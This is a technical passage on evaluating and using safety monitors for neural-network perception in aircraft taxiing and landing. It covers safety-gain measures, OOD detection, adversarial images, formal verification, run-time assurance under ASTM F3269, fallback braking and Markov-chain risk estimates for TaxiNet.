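Counting treats every missed error as equally dangerous and every false alarm as equally costly. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, replace the counts with two quantities that engineers define for their own system. The safety return S measures how safe the system remains after an estimate, and the mission return M measures how well it goes on doing its job. Averaged over the test images, these give three measures:

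safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

residual hazard = S(with a perfect network) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

In the simplest version, S is 0 when the monitor accepts a wrong estimate and 1 otherwise, and M is 0 when it rejects a correct estimate and 1 otherwise. The lenient threshold in the first table then has a safety gain of 0.040, a residual hazard of 0.010 and an availability cost of 0.095. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate of 0.05, and dividing the safety gain by that rate gives the 80% detection rate.

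The results can change completely when the returns describe accidents instead of single images. Guerin and colleagues simulated 53 runs of a car whose network had to detect a pedestrian stepping out from between parked vehicles, with image faults such as smoke and sun flare. The monitor checked the contrast of each image and the consistency of detections between frames, and any alarm stopped the car at once and ended the run.

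| What the returns measure | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On single images, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors with few false alarms. Over full runs, it prevented only about half the accidents and cut driving time by 80%, because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The accident figure is rough because only about eight of the 53 runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor. A vehicle that could restart after stopping would lose less driving time.

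False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability. In another experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and a monitor that rejected a good site could leave the drone with only worse ones. The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* therefore stresses the importance of testing a monitor within the whole system. Engineers can run the same scenario in a simulator with and without the monitor.

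### Unfamiliar images and wrong estimates

Many studies test a monitor by how well it recognises out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this is the wrong target, and Dario and colleagues agree. A network can be right on an unfamiliar image and wrong on a familiar one. Guérin and colleagues call an input "out of model scope" if the network gets it wrong.

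The example uses small photographs of animals and vehicles at increasing brightness. The classifier was right on 93.7% of the originals, then on 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the images became brighter. No brightness level is an obvious boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images.

Suppose engineers label the first brighter level OOD and test a monitor on 1,000 original images and 1,000 brighter ones. A perfect OOD detector would accept all the originals and reject all the brighter images, for an AUROC of 1. But the classifier is wrong on 63 originals and 196 brighter images, so the detector would catch only 76% of the errors. It would also reject 804 correct classifications, a false-alarm rate of 46%. SCOD's AUROC of 1.000 on TaxiNet came from a test of this type, which varied weather and time of day instead of brightness.

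A detector that is poor at recognising unfamiliar inputs can also still help reduce error. *MOOD* (2026), a comparison of OOD detectors for networks that predict material properties, found that the detectors were often close to chance at recognising unfamiliar materials. In most settings, though, rejecting the inputs they scored as most unusual reduced prediction error more than rejecting inputs at random.

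A monitor that reads the network's own activations isn't necessarily better at finding errors than one that doesn't. Guerin and colleagues compared two monitors on brightened photographs, one using the classifier's internal features and the other using the features of a separate autoencoder. According to their figures, the first rejected 23% of the wrong classifications and 23% of the correct ones, no better than rejecting images at random. The second did somewhat better, rejecting 57% of the wrong classifications and 45% of the correct ones.

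Researchers now also use "out of model scope" in a narrower sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies it to images that do not activate the internal features on which the network's estimate normally depends. Such an image can look ordinary and still produce a confident output. A monitor can check during operation whether these features are active.

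### Three monitors on landing images

Dario and colleagues tested three types of monitor in 2026 on the detection of runways during landing. It is one of the few aviation studies to report both the errors a monitor catches and the correct outputs it rejects. The monitors work one after the other:

1. An ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the intended approach. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll by no more than 10 degrees.
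2. An OOD monitor checks the four image properties described earlier, such as brightness.
3. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the network's internal features by box abstraction.

The network was YOLOv5-n, a small object detector suited to real-time use. The data came from LARD, a public set of runway images. Dario and colleagues kept only the 64% of its 12,212 synthetic training images that lay within the intended approach. They split these by runway, with 22 for training and 5 for validation, so that near-identical images could not end up in both sets. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

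A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. If the network missed the runway or drew a false box, the whole image counted as wrong. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The table's last column is the selective risk, calculated from the three published measures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Accepted images that are wrong |
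|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD and internal features | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half, from 0.202 to 0.105. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But the monitors rejected 41% of all images to achieve this, and the network had handled three quarters of the rejected images correctly. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have reduced the residual hazard to about 0.12. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

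Of the monitors used alone, the internal-feature monitor did best. It improved safety about as much as the others, with less than half the penalty. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two caught more errors but barely changed the error rate among accepted images.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the corruption, and they compared only the other two monitors.

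| Corruption | Wrong without a monitor | OOD: residual hazard | OOD: availability cost | Internal features: residual hazard | Internal features: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Gaussian noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |
| Strong fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Moderate frosted-glass blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |

Under strong noise, the OOD monitor rejected every image, which was reasonable because the network was wrong on 82% of them. The internal-feature monitor caught only 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct detections. It probably missed so many errors because it examines the features of each box the network draws, and there may be no box to examine if noise makes the network miss the runway altogether.

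In strong fog, the network was still right on 71% of the images, but the OOD monitor rejected nearly all of these. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. How rare they are depends on the airport, and an aircraft relying on the system in fog would lose it when the pilots could see least.

Dario and colleagues judge that the availability achieved with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical systems. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the three types, so more sophisticated ones may perform better. But the test contained no real images, and real runways could be harder.

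### Searching for conditions that cause failure

A monitor's detection rate means little if the test contains few of the network's errors, so engineers search for conditions that produce them. In the simulator study of TaxiNet, Fremont and colleagues used a toolkit called VerifAI to choose the conditions, run the simulation and record the results. The Boeing team did not reveal which images it had used for training, so the researchers could not know in advance which conditions those images lacked.

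VerifAI turns Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement into a score called robustness, which is 1.5 minus the largest CTE, in metres, during the run. A run with a largest CTE of 1.1 metres scores 0.4, and one with a largest CTE of 4.5 metres scores −3. VerifAI can use these scores to distinguish near misses from safe runs and focus its search on conditions that produce low scores.

Each 30-second run used a different combination of time of day, weather and starting position from the operating range described earlier. Because the aircraft could start well away from the line, it had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of it and then had to stay there. In over 4,000 random runs, the original TaxiNet met this requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

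TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning. At 8 am it did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, while at 2 pm the clouds helped because they hid the aircraft's shadow. At the runway intersection, about 1,450 metres from the start, the typical robustness was around −30, so the aircraft was more than 30 metres off the line.

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network, keeping the number of training images the same.

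| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images from the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

The extra images improved results at the intersection but made them worse along the rest of the runway. The aircraft still typically strayed several metres at the intersection. When the team took the network already retrained on random conditions and trained it further with added intersection images, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues state that the best version's 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a prototype never intended for deployment.

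The search can also concentrate on failures automatically through cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly shifts the choice of conditions towards those that gave the worst runs. After about 1,200 runs with a retrained network, 79% of the starting points being chosen were between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, close to the intersection. The resulting runs contain many errors on which to test a monitor, but their failure rate doesn't predict the rate in service because the sampling over-represents rare conditions by design.

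Other searches found smaller causes. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* traced one TaxiNet failure to a marking on the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch in the image, the aircraft no longer left the runway. Testing a monitor only in different kinds of weather would not have exposed it to this error.

Retraining also changes which errors the network makes. Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures apply only to a particular network in a particular domain, so engineers have to test the monitor again after each retraining.

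### Deliberate changes to the image

An adversarial input is an image altered to mislead a network, often so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) found image disturbances that led a simulated taxiing aircraft off the runway. The system was especially vulnerable at the gaps between the dashes of the centreline. In *GUARDIAN* (2026), altered images could take a simulated aircraft without an additional safety filter past the runway boundary, 10 metres from the centreline.

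A confidence score does not reliably reveal adversarial images. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) showed that a Gaussian process classifier's confidence and uncertainty can both look normal when its output is wrong, even though this type of model is designed to give higher uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs.

An attacker can also corrupt only the confidence score. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) showed that small changes can make a classifier less confident in its correct answers and more confident in its wrong ones without changing any of the answers. An accuracy test would not detect this, but a monitor that used the score would reject good outputs and accept bad ones. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) notes that nearly all such attacks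 have targeted uncertainty due to noise in the data, so evidence about scores designed to reveal gaps in training is much scarcer.

Defences are beginning to cover confidence as well as accuracy. *CalCErt* (2026) calculates guaranteed limits on how much small changes to an image can worsen a classifier's calibration. The method has been tried only on medical images, and the limits hold only for changes up to a specified size.

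### Proving that small changes do no harm

Testing can find a harmful change to an image but can't prove that none exists. Formal verification examines all images within a defined range at once. For a given photograph, a program called a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the network's answer, finds a change that does, or runs out of time.

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) applied this to an experimental Airbus network. The network classifies images taken during taxiing as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. It has about 8,000 neurons and takes images of only 32 by 32 pixels. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, or 85.3%.

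The analysis involved three changes to each of the 1,145 correctly classified images. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, a contrast change stretches or shrinks the differences between pixels, and noise changes each pixel separately. The brightness and noise limits are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The brightness and noise rows cover the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within the overall limit of 80 hours per image.

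| Change | Proved harmless | Harmful change found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 90% | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

The network was far more sensitive to noise than to the other changes, partly because a brightness change is a single number, while noise can combine 1,024 separate pixel changes in the worst possible way. An ordinary camera would almost never produce that combination, so the figures don't mean that mild sensor noise would mislead the network on most images.

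Elboher and colleagues avoided about 60% of the calculations by reusing results. If every brightness change up to 0.3 is harmless, so is every change up to 0.2, and if a change within 0.2 is harmful, the wider range of 0.3 contains it too. Verification is still limited to small networks. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), exact verification is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and the practical limit is a few thousand neurons. TaxiNet's images contain 216,000 numbers, more than 200 times as many as the Airbus classifier's.

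More recent work has the same limit. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers changes in the camera's viewpoint and includes a classifier that decides whether a landing image shows a runway. To make the proofs feasible, the researchers again reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They also left out runways of intermediate size, which made the two classes easier to separate.

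Each of these proofs applies to one photograph and a defined range of changes to it. It doesn't cover the next photograph the camera takes, or a change outside that range, such as the pale seam beside the centreline.

### How little a clean test proves

Suppose a monitor goes through a test of n frames without a single missed error. If the true rate of missed errors is p and the frames are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, engineers set this probability to 5%:

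(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 independent frames without a missed error, the missed-error rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, engineers need 3 million such frames, and aviation requires far lower rates for failures that could be catastrophic. A single missed error in n frames raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

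Only frames on which the network was wrong count as trials for the detection rate. If 100,000 frames contain 100 errors and the monitor catches them all, the rate of missed errors is at most about 3 in 100,000 frames. But the monitor could still miss up to 3% of errors, since it was tested on only 100. If a change of weather made the network wrong ten times as often, missed errors could become at least ten times as common.

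As in calibration, successive frames are not independent. If only one frame every ten seconds counts as new, ten minutes of taxiing gives 60 trials instead of 6,000, and the bound rises from 0.05% to 5%. At that spacing, showing a rate below one in a million would take about 8,300 hours of taxiing without a missed error. If all 500 hours of Airbus's Optimate campaign had tested one unchanged monitor without a missed error, the bound would have been about 1 in 60,000.

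Even a thousand hours without a missed error at a dry airport do not bound the rate of missed errors at a wet one. If engineers respond to a missed error by adjusting the threshold and rerunning the same images, a clean result is no longer evidence, because they have fitted the monitor to those images. They have to restart the count with new images.

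## Acting on a low score: switching, braking and fallback control

Detecting a wrong estimate protects the aircraft only if the response is safe and comes in time. Engineers therefore have to design the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback together. One architecture for this is run-time assurance, in which verified monitors and a verified fallback limit the harm an unverified component can do.

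### Run-time assurance in ASTM F3269

The standards organisation ASTM International first published F3269, a standard for run-time assurance, in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It is mainly for drones, but engineers may also apply it to piloted aircraft. It covers "complex functions", which are functions that engineers haven't developed under accepted aviation methods. For software, these methods include DO-178C, which requires engineers to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing unintended. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that a perception network doesn't fit this approach because engineers can't trace anything in its code back to a requirement.

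The architecture has five parts.

| Part | ASTM's name | Role in taxiing |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified component | Complex function | Perception network, whose estimates steer the aircraft |
| Input check | Input manager | Rejects invalid or inconsistent sensor data |
| Monitor | Safety monitor | Decides whether the network may go on steering |
| Switch | RTA switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source |
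| Fallback | Recovery function | Brakes, or steers by other sensors |

*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces fallback control to the simplex architecture of the late 1990s, in which a simple, well-tested controller protects a more capable one. It states that the monitor, switch and fallback need the same level of assurance as the function they protect. If a wrong position estimate could cause an accident, all three must meet a strict standard.

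This requirement is a problem for many confidence scores. An ensemble or an autoencoder is itself a neural network, so it is as hard to verify as the network it monitors. A box check on activations is easy to program correctly, but correct code doesn't show that the check catches wrong estimates. Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network.

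ASTM distinguishes the predefined bounds, beyond which the system has failed, from the trigger threshold inside them, at which the fallback takes over. For example, engineers might set the bound at a cross-track error (CTE) of 8 metres and the threshold at 5 metres. If the aircraft crosses 5 metres, the fallback may bring it back or hold it safely between the two limits. If the aircraft passes 8 metres, the run-time assurance has failed.

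Run-time assurance covers only conditions in which both the monitor and the fallback work. Suppose engineers have verified the monitor in daylight on wet and dry pavement, and the brakes by day and night but only on dry pavement. Run-time assurance then covers only dry pavement in daylight, and ASTM requires them to use the system only in those conditions.

### How soon the alarm must come

Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second, pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline, with its outer wheels 2 metres from the edge of the pavement. It moves towards the edge at 5 × sin 10° = 0.87 metres per second. If it brakes at 1.5 m/s², it stops after 8.3 metres, having moved 8.3 × sin 10° = 1.45 metres closer to the edge. This leaves 0.55 metres, which the aircraft covers in about 0.6 seconds, so braking must begin within that time.

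For a distance d to the edge, speed v, heading error θ and braking rate b, the time available is

t = d / (v sin θ) − v / (2b)

The table shows how it changes with speed and heading when the wheels are 2 metres from the edge.

| Speed (m/s) | Heading error | Sideways speed (m/s) | Sideways room used by braking (m) | Time before braking must start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10° | 0.43 | 0.36 | 3.8 s |
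| 5 | 5° | 0.44 | 0.73 | 2.9 s |
| 5 | 10° | 0.87 | 1.45 | 0.6 s |
| 10 | 10° | 1.74 | 5.79 | Already too late |

Halving the speed from 5 to 2.5 metres per second gives six times as long to react. Above about 5.9 metres per second, an aircraft at this angle can't stop within the 2 metres even if it brakes at once. If a wet surface halves the braking rate, the aircraft can't stop within the 2 metres at 5 metres per second either, because braking then uses 2.9 metres of sideways room.

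The 0.6 seconds must cover every delay: taking the image, running the network and the monitor, switching, and waiting for the brakes to take effect. ASTM requires engineers to quantify all of these. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the decision must be based on only about three images from a camera that takes ten a second. A rule that waits for a heading error to last ten seconds, like the one used by He and colleagues, would be far too slow here. ASTM allows a human to act as the fallback, but a pilot who wasn't already watching the centreline would probably be too slow as well.

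### Thresholds, repeated alarms and returning to normal

How high the confidence score must be depends on where the aircraft is. Suppose its wheels reach the edge at a CTE of 5 metres, and the monitor gives an error bound of 0.5 metres for each estimate. An estimated CTE of 1 metre leaves at least 3.5 metres of room, enough for the stop in the example. An estimate of 3.5 metres may leave only 1 metre, which is too little. Engineers can therefore let the threshold depend on position and speed, and ASTM permits thresholds that change during operation. However, if the error exceeds the bound, as it can with the pale seam, the aircraft has less room than the system calculates.

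At ten images a second, waiting for three consecutive alarms delays braking by 0.2 seconds, a third of the time available in the example. Waiting for ten delays it by 0.9 seconds, which is more than the time available. The aircraft could instead slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarms continue. This would give the monitor more time to confirm a real problem, and a false alarm would only slow the aircraft slightly.

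Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the network. If a single good score is enough to return control, a score that hovers around the threshold can make the aircraft switch back and forth between the network and the fallback. ASTM calls this chattering and advises designers to prevent it. Designers can set a higher confidence threshold for returning to the network than for leaving it, and require the score to stay above that higher threshold for several seconds.

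Once an aircraft has stopped, its camera keeps photographing the same patch of pavement, so if a marking there caused the alarm, the score may never recover. The aircraft then needs a pilot, a tow or another way to find its position.

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, 2020) treats switching as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices in which each affects the next situation. A program that learned when to switch by trial and error consistently did better than a rule designed by engineers. But under ASTM's architecture, the component that decides when to switch must be verified, and a learned switching rule raises the same verification problem as the network.

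### The Collins Aerospace demonstration

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota to apply the architecture to Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The work was part of the same DARPA programme as TaxiNet. The team combined four monitors, which Cofer describes as follows.

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
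| GPS | Estimates CTE by adding up GPS velocity over time | First choice |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Estimates CTE by adding up measured accelerations | When both GPS and computer vision are unavailable |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To allow a return to normal after slowing or halting |

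A selector continually chooses the monitor whose estimate has the highest confidence. A second program, the contingency manager, then commands the aircraft to taxi at normal speed, slow down or halt. The command is based on the aircraft's present position and where it would stop if it braked now, as in the timing example. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, gives the network time to improve its estimate and lets the monitor's uncertainty fall. This avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

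To simulate a defect, the team deliberately trained one network only on morning images and then had it steer at 4 pm. This produced the intended unsafe behaviour when the aircraft ran without protection, but the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe when protection was on. In another run, a network trained only on afternoon images steered at noon, and the system slowed or halted the aircraft according to its predicted CTE. Cofer shows individual runs, which establish that the architecture can work but don't provide rates of missed errors or false alarms.

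The team monitored position directly because the safety requirement is to keep the aircraft on the pavement. A confidence score is only indirect evidence of whether the aircraft is there, whereas a position monitor can catch a dangerous error whatever its cause. The monitor also doesn't have to be accurate enough to steer by.

The position monitors can still fail, and their failures are not always independent. A velocity error of 0.02 metres per second shifts the GPS estimate by 1.2 metres in a minute, so the system corrects this drift by resetting the GPS position using the computer-vision estimate. If the edge detector followed the pale seam, the reset would introduce the same error into the GPS monitor. The error could also reach the inertial monitor, which starts from the best GPS or vision estimate.

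The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that both programs make the specified decision for the inputs they receive. These proofs can't establish that a position estimate is correct.

### Keeping a safe stop within reach

An aircraft approaching the edge at 10 metres per second may be unable to stop safely by the time the alarm comes. A controller can prevent this by keeping the aircraft in states from which it can still stop safely. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) tested such a controller in the X-Plane simulator, requiring the aircraft to stay within 6 metres of the centreline.

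The controller is designed to tolerate errors of up to 1.3 metres in the CTE estimate and 7 degrees in the HE estimate. An estimate within both limits counts as reliable, and anything worse is a perception fault. Wider limits would make the controller more cautious in ordinary taxiing, while narrower ones would trigger the fallback more often.

The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again from the new position. Each time, it makes two plans. The normal plan follows the centreline using the network's estimates. The fallback plan brakes to a stop using only the aircraft's measured speed, and it must keep the aircraft on the runway for every error within the tolerated limits. Both plans start with the same action, so if an alarm comes at the next step, the aircraft has already started a valid fallback plan and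 can continue with it.

Suppose the network estimates that the aircraft is moving parallel to the centreline at 5 metres per second. The true heading could be 7 degrees off, in which case the aircraft could move 1.0 metre sideways while braking, based on the braking figures from the timing example. The true CTE could also be 1.3 metres larger than estimated. Ignoring delays, the controller must therefore keep the estimated CTE below 6 − 1.3 − 1.0 = 3.7 metres. If the aircraft drifts further out, the controller must slow it down or steer it back, even if there has been no alarm.

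The fallback plan is guaranteed to work only if the alarm comes no later than the first perception fault. As the alarm score, Sinha and colleagues used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same images as the perception network. They calibrated it with a version of conformal prediction that treats a whole taxi run as one unit:

1. Taxi in the new conditions with access to the aircraft's true position, and trigger the fallback at the first perception fault.
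2. For each run with a fault, record the autoencoder's score at that moment.
3. Sort the recorded scores and set the threshold low enough that only a chosen share of them would fail to raise an alarm.

Suppose 99 runs contain a fault and the chosen share is 5%. The monitor raises an alarm for any score above the fifth-lowest of the 99. By the same ranking argument as for single images, it misses the first fault in 5% of new runs that contain one. The published guarantee adds 1/(n + 1) to this share, where n is the number of runs with a fault, so the limit here is 6%. Neighbouring images are correlated, but the method takes only one score from each run, so only the runs need to be independent.

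One drawback is that the monitor raises an alarm every time unless engineers have enough runs that contain a fault. They need at least 20 such runs for a 5% miss rate and about 10,000 for a miss rate of one in 10,000.

Sinha and colleagues trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. They then simulated runs that started in clear weather and changed at a random time to conditions such as rain, snow or night, with the type and severity also chosen at random. In one example without the safety system, rain began after 20 seconds and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway.

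Calibration used 100 runs and testing used 900. The measured rate of missed faults stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting. The false-alarm rate was close to zero even with the limit set at 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft would have ended off the runway without it.

The remaining stops, up to a fifth, weren't needed to keep the aircraft on the runway. Not all of them count as false alarms, because Sinha and colleagues define a false alarm as a fallback in a run where no perception fault occurs. By this definition, a monitor can have almost no false alarms and still stop aircraft that would have recovered on their own.

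The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The calibration runs must come from the same mix of conditions as later operation, and engineers need the aircraft's true position throughout them.
- The same controller must be in use in both. If the conditions or the controller change how faults look, the guaranteed limit rises by a measure of that difference, which engineers generally can't calculate in advance.
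- The speed sensors must stay accurate when the camera-based estimate fails.
- A stopped aircraft must be safe.

The first assumption would fail at an airport where pale repair seams appeared after calibration. The system also can't return to normal operation after an alarm, so every false alarm ends the run.

### Detecting failures of the whole system

In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023), Somil Bansal's group at the University of Southern California trained a monitor to recognise images that come before an accident, whether or not the network's estimate is accurate. They used TaxiNet to steer a simulated Cessna Caravan at 5 metres per second and calculated the backward reachable tube, the set of starting positions and headings from which the aircraft would leave the runway within 8 seconds. They labelled every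 image taken from inside this set as dangerous.

Gupta and colleagues did this for three runways at 9 am and 9 pm, under clear and overcast skies. They trained an image classifier on 240,000 labelled images, then tested it at 5 pm on the same three runways and on runways at Newark and San Francisco. It caught between 90% and 97% of the dangerous images, with the lowest rate at San Francisco.

The monitor learned to recognise markings that TaxiNet mistakes for the centreline. It also learned that some positions near the edge are dangerous by day but safe at night, when the runway lights help the network. It failed mostly in borderline cases, where two nearly identical images can lead to different outcomes. It also did poorly on yellow lines, which caused TaxiNet to make errors but were missing from the monitor's training runways. The monitor could also fail on the pale seam for the same reason.

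The fallback lowers the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second each time the monitor flags an image, and TaxiNet resumes full control at the first image that passes. In one test case, the share of starting states that led off the runway fell from 25.75% to 18.24%, so more than two thirds of the failures remained.

The gentle braking is probably one reason. With the monitor added, the system ran at 25 cycles a second instead of 33. If each cycle lowers the speed once, the aircraft brakes at 0.25 m/s² and needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop from 5 metres per second. With a heading error of 10 degrees, it would move 8.7 metres sideways before stopping. The improvement may also be overstated if Gupta and colleagues used the same 8-second limit for both figures, because a slower aircraft might still leave the runway after the 8 seconds.

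A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, extends the method to five runways, three times of day and two cloud conditions. It uses a neural network to approximate the set of dangerous starting states. The approximation took about 15 hours to compute, compared with an estimated 70 days to simulate runs from a million starting points.

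The successor also uses conformal prediction to limit how many dangerous images the monitor misses. The researchers calibrate only on dangerous images, so that good results on safe ones can't offset the misses. The guarantee applies to single images from the conditions used for calibration. It doesn't ensure that the alarm comes early enough, because the aircraft sometimes starts too close to the edge to turn back in time.

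Recent work on driving also suggests that the fallback is a bigger problem than detection. In all 30 simulated failures analysed in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the fallback activated but could not recover, while detection was late or missing in only nine. Dense traffic and tight routes left the fallback too little room to recover.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

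Braking to a halt is a good fallback on an empty taxiway, but on an active runway it can leave the aircraft in the path of another. A landing airliner at 70 metres per second covers 5 kilometres in about 70 seconds. Air traffic controllers can order it to abandon the landing if they learn of the stopped aircraft in time. The Collins team therefore made avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway one of its safety aims.

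The right fallback depends on where the aircraft is. Before it enters a runway, it should stop. Once it is on the runway, it may be safer to keep moving slowly and use another source of position to steer off. At 5 metres per second, an aircraft 40 metres long takes 17 seconds to fully clear a runway 45 metres wide. An inertial estimate with a sideways velocity error of 0.1 metres per second would be off by 1.7 metres by then, which may be good enough for a straight crossing. Relying on that estimate over a long stretch with turns would be much riskier.

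Sinha and colleagues simulated a similar problem with a drone that had to fly across a busy road. Its fallback was to land, which was safe on either side of the road but not on it. Their controller slowed the drone before the road and let it cross only after finding a plan that would reach the far side without the camera. With another controller, which looked for a fallback only once perception had failed, the drone had to crash-land on the road. An aircraft could likewise wait at a runway crossing until it has a way to get across without the perception network.

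An aircraft can't stop in the air, so if its vision system fails during landing, it has to use another source of guidance or climb away and try again. Valentin and colleagues propose using the network's predicted uncertainty to decide whether the vision system is available during an approach. A false alarm may then lead to an unnecessary second approach, and a missed error leaves much less time to recover than it would on a taxiway.

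## From per-image confidence to the risk of leaving the taxiway

Engineers can measure how often a monitor misses a wrong estimate on single images, but the safety requirement is that the aircraft stays on the pavement for a whole taxi run. The miss rate per image isn't enough to determine the risk per run, because the harm from an error depends on the errors before and after it and on how the controller reacts.

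A network that is wrong on 60 of the 6,000 images in a ten-minute run has an error rate of 1%, whether the errors are scattered or consecutive. If they are consecutive, they steer the aircraft towards a false centreline for six seconds.

Errors can also build up through the controller. If it steers using a wrong estimate, the next image comes from a different position, where the network may be less accurate. In one set of Boeing's images, TaxiNet assigned the correct position class to 84% of images taken from the middle of the taxiway, but only 25% of those taken from the far left.

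### A Markov chain of the taxiing system

In their 2023 closed-loop study of TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the risk of a whole run from the errors on single images. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities, in five steps:

1. Divide the aircraft's possible positions into five CTE classes and its headings into three HE classes.
2. Run TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and count how often it reports each class for each true class. This table of counts is a confusion matrix.
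3. Divide each count by the total for its true class to get a probability.
4. Add a controller that uses the estimated classes to choose between going straight, turning left and turning right, and a simple model of how each action moves the aircraft.
5. Use PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, to find the chance of a failure.

The two failures are leaving the taxiway, which means a cross-track error (CTE) of more than 8 metres, and turning more than 35 degrees from the centreline, which would make the aircraft hard to manoeuvre. The resulting model is a Markov chain, so the probabilities for its next state depend only on its present one.

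The probabilities for heading show that TaxiNet is much better at recognising an aircraft that points left than one that points right.

| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight. With a probability of 0.27, the estimates make the controller steer right, usually because the network has read the heading as left. The aircraft is then one class to the right of the centre and pointing right. With a probability of 0.20, the next estimates make the controller go straight on instead of turning back, which takes the aircraft into the outermost class. With a probability of 0.17, the controller goes straight on once more and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The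 probability of the whole sequence is

0.27 × 0.20 × 0.17 ≈ 0.009

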